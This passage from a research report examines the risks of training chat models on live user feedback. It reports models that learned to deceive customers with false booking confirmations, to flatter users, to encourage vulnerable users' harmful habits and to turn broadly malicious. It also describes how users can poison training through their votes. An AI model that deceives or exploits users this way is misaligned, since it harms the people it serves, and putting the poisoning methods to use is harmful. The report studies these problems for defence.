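The team limited the damage by trying several weights and favouring the moderate one. For future work, they suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high enough, so that a charming goodbye can't make up for a useless answer, as it can in a weighted sum.

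The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which may also be harmful. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that fine-tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11.0 points when the prompt also stated something the user believed.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of a model flattering real users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

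OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the GPT‑4o update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

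A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.21 to 0.15. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.20 to 0.18, and training pushes the policy toward flattery.

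OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, a step that a loop without review lacks. The offline tests generally looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response. Its A/B tests use measures such as thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them.

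OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days after the rollout. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy tests and to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

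This partly supports Cursor's argument, since wide release exposed within days a problem the tests had missed. But the users in the A/B test had liked the same model, so an automated loop that relied on their approval would have kept it. The evidence about the cause is limited. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and has not published a comparison with an update that left out the thumbs signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

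Users who dislike flattery may also stop providing feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some users who noticed flattery and stopped chatting with the model, using it only for practical tasks. Suppose 80 out of 100 users enjoy flattery and approve of 80% of replies, while the other 20 dislike it and approve of 10%. Overall approval is 66%. If half of those 20 leave, approval rises to about 72%, although the replies haven't changed.

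Some of the users most at risk may find it hard to object. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for people's well-being, describes reports of users who became caught up in delusions. They told the chatbot they were afraid or unsure about what was happening, and it kept affirming their interpretation. Training a model on these users' approval could make this worse.

### Hidden errors and susceptible users

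Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already simulated such a loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and a language model rated its replies as those users would. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on both with KTO, then used the new version in the next round.

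In one setting, customers wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed. They couldn't see the failure, and they gave poor ratings when the model mentioned an error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the customer out of booking. A real customer couldn't complain about a false confirmation until later, perhaps when trying to check in at the hotel.

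In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as drinking or gambling. Even when only 2% of users wanted the chatbot to encourage the habit, it learned to encourage those users and gave the rest proper advice. In one published example, it told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to take medicines from work and sell them was clever.

Suppose the susceptible 2% of users score encouragement +1 and candour −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that is candid with everyone averages 0.96, and one that encourages only the susceptible users averages 1.00. The developer sees almost no change in the average, but the reward in the susceptible users' chats rises from −1 to +1, so training pushes the model strongly towards encouraging them.

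The model had notes about each user's character, including whether they were gullible, but the harmful behaviour didn't depend on that information. The model learned it even faster in a version where susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model used the rest of the conversation, and acted harmfully with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

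Williams and colleagues expect adapters for individual users to make the problem worse. A shared model has to learn which users are susceptible, but a susceptible user's own adapter trains only on that user's feedback, so no one else's feedback can counter it.

Two methods of preventing the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even when they made up as much as 75% of it, reduced harmful behaviour only a little, although the model did better on safety tests. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer customers away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

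The problem isn't specific to KTO. The first experiments trained the model only to imitate the top-rated conversations and produced similar results, though learning was slower and less reliable.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores showed no difference.

The experiments show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are. The researchers instructed the simulator to have susceptible users reward encouragement, and the model's instructions in the booking task stated that customers couldn't see errors.

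Later evidence comes from real users but concerns milder behaviour. The GPT-4o update and Meta's goodbyes both involved real people's approval, but neither OpenAI nor Han and colleagues reported that the model singled out susceptible users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 rounds of training for engagement with millions of users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports sustained gains in engagement, but lists principled detection of reward hacking as an unsolved problem.

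Another approach is to change when people give feedback. *RLHS* (2025) found that ratings given right after a consultation often misjudged how useful the advice was, and that training on them moved models away from users' goals. It proposes having a model simulate the likely outcome and showing that to evaluators before they rate the advice. A live service could instead wait for the real outcome, for example by asking about a hotel booking after the stay. This would reveal a false booking confirmation, but the feedback would arrive long after the adapter had changed.

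### How far to push a learned reward

Even if users judge every reply correctly, a reward model trained on their judgments can fail when the policy is optimised too heavily against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They trained other reward models on those scores, then optimised GPT-3-style policies against them. As training continued, the learned reward model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell.

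For reinforcement learning, the curve for true quality was

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_init)

Here π_init is the policy before this training, and α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its slope is zero. The table shows the curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| KL divergence from the starting policy | Change in true quality |
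|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 |
| 4 | +1.31 |
| 7.4 | +1.36 (the peak) |
| 16 | +1.23 |
| 36 | +0.62 |
| 64 | −0.32 |

For any positive α and β, the gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value where the gain peaks.

The drop suggests that the reward model makes larger or more systematic errors on replies unlike those it was trained on. Simple random noise can't explain it. If the learned score were true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, true quality would keep rising by half as much as the score.

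In these experiments, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved, but didn't improve true quality at any given distance. More training data did help, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A typical developer in the Cider Chat logs gave about eight recognisable reactions in nine weeks, and at that rate would need more than 40 years to reach 2,000. Reward models built on today's stronger language models may need less data, but one person's chats would still be a poor basis for training one.

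Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality. Correcting for reply length didn't eliminate the over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also finds it when a system simply generates several replies and picks the one with the highest score.

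A live loop can keep collecting judgments on its newest replies, which should help the reward model stay accurate as the replies change. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model instead of people to judge replies. Retraining the reward model on new judgments narrowed the gap between its scores and true quality, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Pooling the judgments from every round worked better than using only the latest ones.

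Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth. This is a reason to train a new adapter from the base model at intervals instead of always continuing to train the previous one. But new judgments helped in this experiment because they were correct by definition, and if real users prefer flattery, their new judgments will repeat the error.

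Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

K limits how selective the policy can be, and log M limits how much can be learned from the data about which replies are best. Once K exceeds about log M, increasing it further brings no real improvement and risks over-optimisation. The gain also grows very slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

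They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, although log M without the square root fitted about equally well for the smallest learned reward model. They selected or reweighted replies that a model had already written, rather than training a policy.

If a loop collects the same number of judgments every night, the formula implies that the safe distance from the base model grows ever more slowly. Between night 10 and night 100, the data grows tenfold but the KL limit rises by only 2.3. A policy that moves away from the base at a steady rate will eventually pass that limit, even if each nightly step is small. The exact figure may be too strict for a live loop, because the theory assumes that the developer chose in advance which replies to compare, and judgments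 on the policy's newest replies may be more informative.

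## Unsafe behaviour and private facts learned from ordinary chats

Some chats contain things that a model should not learn. One user may ask for help with a crime and be pleased with the answer. Another may thank the model for a letter that contains her diagnosis and insurance number. Neither user is attacking the service, and a judge that correctly identifies both as satisfied will still accept both replies as examples to imitate.

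### Praise for harmful replies

Liu and colleagues read some of the prompts that had led to praise. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many came from users who were trying to jailbreak the model (get it to break its safety rules) and praised it as encouragement. The paper reproduces a chat in which a user praises a jailbroken model's replies. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise were the best written on average. How much a developer can trust praise therefore depends partly on who uses the service.

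Praise for harmful replies is rare, but users almost never praise a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for help with fraud, and users praise half of the replies that help and 1% of the refusals. Out of 100 such requests, the judge accepts on average 2.5 replies that help and about one refusal. If training matches the accepted replies exactly, as in the flattery example, the model will help with 72% of such requests after one night and 99% after two. Flattery spread much more slowly because users only slightly preferred it to candour.

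Harmful examples can do damage even when they make up a small share of the training data, although real training is less exact and three or four could get lost among thousands of harmless ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which 5% of the training data consisted of harmful questions with answers. After ordinary LoRA training on this data, 94% to 96% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. With SaLoRA, a version of LoRA designed to preserve safe behaviour, 84% to 88% still succeeded. The researchers planted the harmful examples deliberately, but an adapter would learn the same thing if they came from satisfied users.

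The reward half of the update can push the model in the same direction. Peng and colleagues found that users' complaints about refusals can lead a reward model to score refusals lower.

One remedy is to train on refusals as well. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) first updated all the weights of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on a mixture of refusals and general data. Jailbreaks almost stopped working, but the model's reasoning and open-ended writing got much worse. Models trained this way also often refused harmless requests. Training an adapter on refusals alone made the models much safer with little loss of skill. In one comparison, scores fell by 3% on knowledge and 4% on code, and rose by 18% on maths.

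That adapter was trained only for safety. In a live loop, the same adapter would also train on chats whose users reward unsafe behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' simulations of such a loop, adding safety examples did little to help.

### Harmless examples can weaken refusals too

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary, harmless data could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so removing every harmful chat would not fully solve the problem.

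Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training on harmless examples makes chat models comply with more harmful requests. They used eight models with 8 to 32 billion weights, trained 120 rank-16 adapters on 1,600 harmless examples each, and fully fine-tuned two of the models for comparison. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points with 66 of the 120 adapters and in all 18 fully fine-tuned versions.

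The kind of training data made a large difference. The table shows how often four of the models complied with harmful requests before and after adapter training. The instruction data mixed everyday writing, questions and coding requests.

| Model | Before training | After instruction data | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34% to 59% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23% to 34% | 1.4% to 3.8% |
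| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46% to 92% | 22% to 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13% to 22% | 0.3% to 1.0% |

Full fine-tuning on the instruction data did more damage, raising Llama's rate to between 54% and 84%. Chats with a general assistant are much more like the instruction data than like a set of maths problems, so a live loop probably carries the higher risk. Narrow data isn't always safe, though, since the maths problems weakened refusals in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points.

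The change also happens quickly. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points, and 9 of those points came within the first 200 examples. A busy service could collect that many accepted replies in minutes.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that scores how harmful a request is from the model's internal activations, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, even in the model that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. But just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in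 the others.

For example, the original Llama refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on harmless instruction data, it began its answer with "Plan the heist". Its activations still marked the request as harmful, but this no longer led to a refusal. Cao and colleagues don't know why harmless data weakens refusals, or whether the change just before the answer causes the weakening or only accompanies it.

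Other studies differ on how serious the problem is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council (2026) trained adapters of rank 16 and 64 on tasks with checkable answers. Safety usually fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, both of their 8-billion-weight models gave about as many harmful replies as before training. Safety tests can also mislead. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

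Training on harmless data can even increase refusals. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, it raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-weight Llama from 82% to 95% with ordinary LoRA and to 99% with SaLoRA. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a collection of maths problems that left the same model's refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' test. The paper's own training method, also called RefusalGuard, preserved much more of the model's safety with competitive maths scores. Because these results are so inconsistent, a developer can't assume that a set of harmless chats is safe to train on and has to test the adapter.

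Cao and colleagues trained on answers from existing datasets, whereas the accepted examples in a live loop are the model's own recent replies. Training on those tends to change a model less, as Shenfeld and colleagues found for other skills, so it might also weaken refusals less, though this is untested.

Agents that store their experience as notes can also become less safe over time, even though their weights never change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that notes from harmless tasks made all seven models tested more likely to carry out harmful tasks. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that routine chats could change an agent's notes so that it asked for confirmation less often.

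### How a narrow fault spreads

Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful in areas that the training data never covered, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious answers, such as advising users to electrocute themselves.

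*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that training models on bad advice caused emergent misalignment. The advice covered health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. This is a risk when training on live chats, because users are more likely to thank a model for a mistake they don't notice.

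Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. The training included no bad answers for the model to imitate, so reward alone can cause this misalignment.

Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the training loss because it makes bad car advice more likely, but that character also behaves badly in other situations. They found an activation pattern in GPT-4o that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

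How much bad data this takes depends on the subject. In mixtures of good and bad examples, Wang and colleagues first saw misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 examples. They saw noticeable moral misalignment only above 75% bad data in finance, health and law, and none from code. (They conclude that even 10% is dangerous, but their own results on moral alignment don't support that.)

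Even a very small adapter can produce the effect. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues did so with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, and in models with as few as half a billion weights. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 numbers. Turner and colleagues also found that a model with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent in 99% of its answers.

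Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models using adapters of rank 32 and 13 sets of bad training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

Δ is the share of the possible worsening that occurred. For example, if a model initially deceives in 50% of the test cases and Δ is 0.425, the rate rises to about 71%.

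| Model | Average Δ over eight behaviours | Δ for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Adapters trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change, so the bad answers were responsible. Larger models were not consistently safer. Qwen3.8-27B may have been unaffected because its unusual design meant that the adapters changed its attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of general ability, which could explain part of its high score. Each combination of model and data was trained only once.

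Most earlier studies counted malicious answers to a small set of open questions, often just eight. That test can miss a lot of harmful behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code or bad maths scored zero on it, although insecure code increased discrimination (Δ = 0.18) and bad maths increased deception (Δ = 0.31). A test of refusals can also miss emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their responses to harmful requests on a standard jailbreak test changed little.

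A few good chats may not undo the harm from bad ones, though some evidence suggests the damage is easy to repair. Wang and colleagues reversed the effects of insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Rao and colleagues at first needed only about 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Starting with a better-behaved base model may not help, since models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that had learned better behaviour in pretraining still became misaligned.

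It is much less certain that ordinary chats would cause emergent misalignment. In the earlier example of polite users, a quarter of thanked replies were failures when the model succeeded half the time. Wang and colleagues found that the same share of bad health advice was enough to cause emergent misalignment. But a language model wrote their bad answers to be wrong, whereas a live model's failures are mostly unintended mistakes spread over many subjects. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, it became misaligned only when it also became slightly incoherent. The risk seems highest when users consistently reward one kind of bad advice that they can't check.

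### Reading an adapter's weights for signs of harm

Testing every new adapter with hundreds of harmful questions takes time. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tried to detect harmful training from the adapter's weights, without running the model.

Paul made 38 adapters, nearly all of rank 8, for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Ten were healthy, trained with SFT on replies that people preferred. Eight were trained with DPO on reversed preferences, to favour the more harmful reply in each pair. Another six used reversed preferences about helpfulness. Most of the rest were made without training, by writing a chosen direction straight into the adapter.

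For each adapted matrix, Paul computed the correction BA and split it into its main directions and their strengths. The measurements included the correction's size, how evenly it was spread over those directions, and how closely the directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier trained on 23 adapters correctly labelled all 11 test adapters as healthy or altered.

The adapters trained to favour harmful replies complied with 26.6% of 330 harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy adapters. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. That correlation mostly reflects the gap between healthy and altered adapters, so the score gives little information about how harmful an altered adapter is. The size of the correction ranked the adapters trained to favour harmful replies almost perfectly by harmful compliance,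 but Paul had not planned that analysis in advance.

The classifier failed completely on a method it hadn't seen. When Paul trained it on healthy and DPO adapters, it rated every adapter made by inserting a direction as healthier than every DPO adapter. The adapters made by inserting a direction produced gibberish, though, so this result may not show how the classifier would perform on other methods that produce working adapters.

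A more basic problem is that the healthy adapters were all trained with SFT and the harmful ones with DPO, so the classifier could partly have learned to tell the two training methods apart. It did distinguish reversed harmlessness from reversed helpfulness, both trained with DPO, but the test included only five adapters. A nightly update that combines SFT and DPO might register as abnormal whether or not it was harmful. A developer would need to train healthy and harmful adapters with the same combined loss, then train a new classifier on them.

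Warning signs also appear in the model's activations. Cao and colleagues' probe ranked fine-tuned versions of a model by how much their refusals had weakened, with absolute rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.93. The probe requires harmful requests but no written answers or judge. Wang and colleagues saw their toxic-persona pattern become more active with only 5% bad data, when their misalignment test still found no misalignment.

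### How an adapter learns a private fact

Suppose a user asks for a letter to her insurer. The reply contains her name, policy number and diagnosis, and she writes, "Perfect, thanks." The judge accepts the reply, so SFT makes the whole letter more likely, including her policy number.

When a reply repeats a number the user gave, how much the adapter memorises depends on what else is in the training example. If the example includes the message in which the user gave the number, the model can copy the digits from it and has little to learn. But if the user gave the number ten messages earlier and the trainer keeps only the last exchange to save memory, nothing in the prompt predicts the digits. Training can then make them likely only by storing them in the weights.

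SFT also pushes hardest on rare strings. The push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. For a common word with p = 0.95, 1 − p is 0.05. For a digit that could equally well be any of ten, it is 0.9, or 18 times as much. Each time the same letter returns in training, its digits become a little more likely.

A small adapter has enough room to store private facts from chats. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so a 35-megabyte adapter could in principle hold more than 8 million of them, although training stores facts far less efficiently.

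*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes several ways a model can reveal a private fact from its training data. In verbatim memorisation, the model produces the fact when given the text that came just before it in the training data. In associative memorisation, a related detail such as the person's name is enough. Extractable memorisation is the most worrying for a shared adapter, because a general request with no personal details can produce the fact. For example, a stranger who asks for a sample insurance letter might get one with a real policy number.

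### How much do LoRA adapters memorise?

Studies conflict on whether LoRA prevents models from memorising training data. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) trained models with LoRA on personal data for 20 passes and then tried to extract it. LoRA did not prevent memorisation, and the results were similar without it. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA were highly resistant to extraction, even under looser definitions of memorisation.

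Differences in how often the data was repeated and how the model was attacked could explain much of this. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model memorised significantly more when medical records occurred several times, and that longer prompts recovered more of them. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation also increased with LoRA rank, which sets the adapter's size, then levelled off.

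Replay can make a live loop train on the same example twenty times. In Kongsilp's loop, some examples stayed in training for around three weeks, which would make an adapter more likely to memorise any private details in them. A developer could remove personal details from examples before storing them, but the adapter would still train each night on any that the filter missed.

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* also tests a defence that smooths the fine-tuned model's predictions. The researchers planted random strings, called canaries, in the training data and measured how well the model had learned them. Repeating the canaries more often increased memorisation with the other methods, but with smoothing the results stayed close to chance in five of six settings.

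Separate adapters prevent one user's facts from reaching another through the weights, provided the server always loads the right one. But each adapter trains on few examples and may repeat them many times, so it could memorise more of its owner's private details. Anyone who obtains the adapter file could try to extract those details. Separate adapters can also be less safe, because no other users' feedback counters the bad behaviour an adapter learns from its owner.

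### Why deleting a chat is not enough

When a user deletes a chat, the service can remove it from the logs, but the adapter keeps whatever it learned from that chat. The developer can't simply subtract that night's change from the weights, because every later update started from the changed adapter and would have been different without that change. A private fact from the chat may also have spread, since a later version of the model could repeat it in a reply that the judge accepts as a new training example. The same problems arise when a user opts out of training after an update, because opting out only keeps later chats out of the data.

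The reliable way to remove the fact is to go back to an adapter from before the chat and repeat all later training without that chat. The developer would also have to remove any later replies that repeated the fact from the data. If a user deletes a 30-day-old chat, the developer must repeat 30 nights of updates. One rerun could handle many deletion requests, but users would have to wait for it.

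Deleting the whole adapter is much simpler, provided nobody has merged it into the base model, but this also removes everything useful it learned. That may be acceptable for one person's adapter, but with a shared adapter, one deletion request would take the improvements away from everyone.

Differentially private training limits what the adapter can learn about any one person. The trainer caps how much each user's chats can change an update, then adds random noise to hide their remaining influence. Apart from a small allowance for failure, including one user's chats can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

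For example, suppose a model trained without a user's chats would have a one in a billion chance of producing her nine-digit policy number. With ε = 1, training on her chats could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a billion. But repeated updates weaken the guarantee. If her letter stays in the training data for 20 nights at ε = 1 a night, the simplest bound is the sum, ε = 20, which would allow a probability of almost 50%. At ε = 0.1 a night, the total is 2 and the limit is 7.4 in a billion, but the lower ε requires much more noise.

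With millions of users, the noise largely averages out, and common lessons survive because they appear in many people's chats. Rare lessons tend to disappear along with the private facts, because the method suppresses whatever comes from a single user, whether it is an expert's useful correction or a patient's policy number. The method also makes little sense for a personal adapter, because the guarantee would require the adapter to come out nearly the same with or without its owner's chats, so it could hardly be personalised.

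## Deliberate poisoning by users and the screening of chats

Poisoning is the deliberate use of chats or ratings to change what a model learns. The users in the last section wanted a letter or an answer, and the model picked up something harmful by accident. Other people will try to poison the model, and anyone with an account can attempt it if the training loop has no review.

### How much one user counts

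Every reply that the trainer uses adds a gradient to the update, so the user who wrote the prompt and reacted to the answer slightly changes the weights. If users share an adapter, the change affects the model for all of them.

One user's influence depends on how many others give feedback, and far fewer people give feedback than use the service. Suppose 10,000 users each send 100 messages in a month and rate 0.6% of the replies, the rate among developers on Cider Chat. They would produce 6,000 ratings. Someone who joins them and rates 200 replies is about 0.01% of the users but supplies 3.2% of the ratings. If the others rated only 0.1% of replies, the rate for hearts on Meta's chatbot, the same person would supply 17%.

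Averaging the SFT loss over only a handful of accepted replies can magnify this further. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats the result of preference training as a weighted sum over the raters, and finds it harder to manipulate when raters can express only which reply they prefer and not how strongly. A single press of a thumbs button doesn't record strength, but a user who can press it 200 times on one subject can express strength through repetition.

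When each user has a separate adapter, an attacker's votes change only the attacker's own model. This prevents attackers from spreading false news to other users through the model, but not from training their own model to help with crimes. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer continual personalisation towards unsafe behaviour. An adapter shared by a firm of 20 people is also vulnerable, because one resentful employee may supply a large part of its data.

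### Votes that changed the shared model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the model's replies. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false or unsafe reply, then votes for that reply when it appears.

They used KTO to train a rank-16 adapter on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and cross-checked the results on a Qwen model of similar size. The standard training set had 2,000 rated replies, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary ratings.

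One version of the attack promoted false statements about invented animals. The model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had phrased the prompts. A second version promoted false financial news, such as a sudden crash in share prices, and raised the rate from 34% to 80.7%. The starting rate was high because small models tend to guess about such things. A third version promoted code that skips the check on a website's security certificate. The trained model chose this code in 53% of two-option questions, about what guessing would give, but also wrote the flaw into 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so an ordinary benchmark would not have exposed the attack.

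The false facts had a much weaker effect when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its earlier answers about the animals and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the poisoned answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does occasionally, such as writing careless code, than to make it accept a new fact.

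The adapter had enough capacity to learn the false facts. When the researchers put these facts directly into the training data as answers to plain questions, which no ordinary user can do, the model chose them in 97% of two-option questions and stated them in 93% of open answers.

Changing the training method also weakened the attack. With DPO, the poisoned answer appeared in 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but the numbers look far smaller. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports similarly that adapters trained with DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs learned the poisoned preference, but that it carried over only partly to the replies they wrote. This may be because DPO doesn't directly make the preferred reply likely. If so, a loop that adds SFT on accepted replies would probably lose some of that protection.

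Hillel and colleagues used a program to assemble the logs and trained only once. They did not attack a live service or test whether the false claims would survive further nights of honest feedback. They also assumed that a single user could cast 200 votes without anyone noticing.

### Does the number or the share matter?

In the test with false news, honest feedback mostly failed to offset a few bad votes. A hundred poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

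Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the trainer goes once through N examples in batches of B, with learning rate η. A poisoned example with gradient g moves the weights by about ηg/B in whichever batch it falls, so m similar examples move them by

total push ≈ ηmg/B

N doesn't appear in the result. More honest data makes the training longer, but it cancels the effect of the poisoned chats only if it pushes the model the other way, and 10,000 ratings of recipes and cover letters have little bearing on a rumour about share prices. Hillel and colleagues propose much the same explanation. The result is only approximate, because the usual optimizer rescales each step. It also changes if the developer trains each night on a fixed number of examples drawn at random from the logs. The poisoned share of the logs then matters, because adding honest chats means that fewer poisoned ones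 get drawn.

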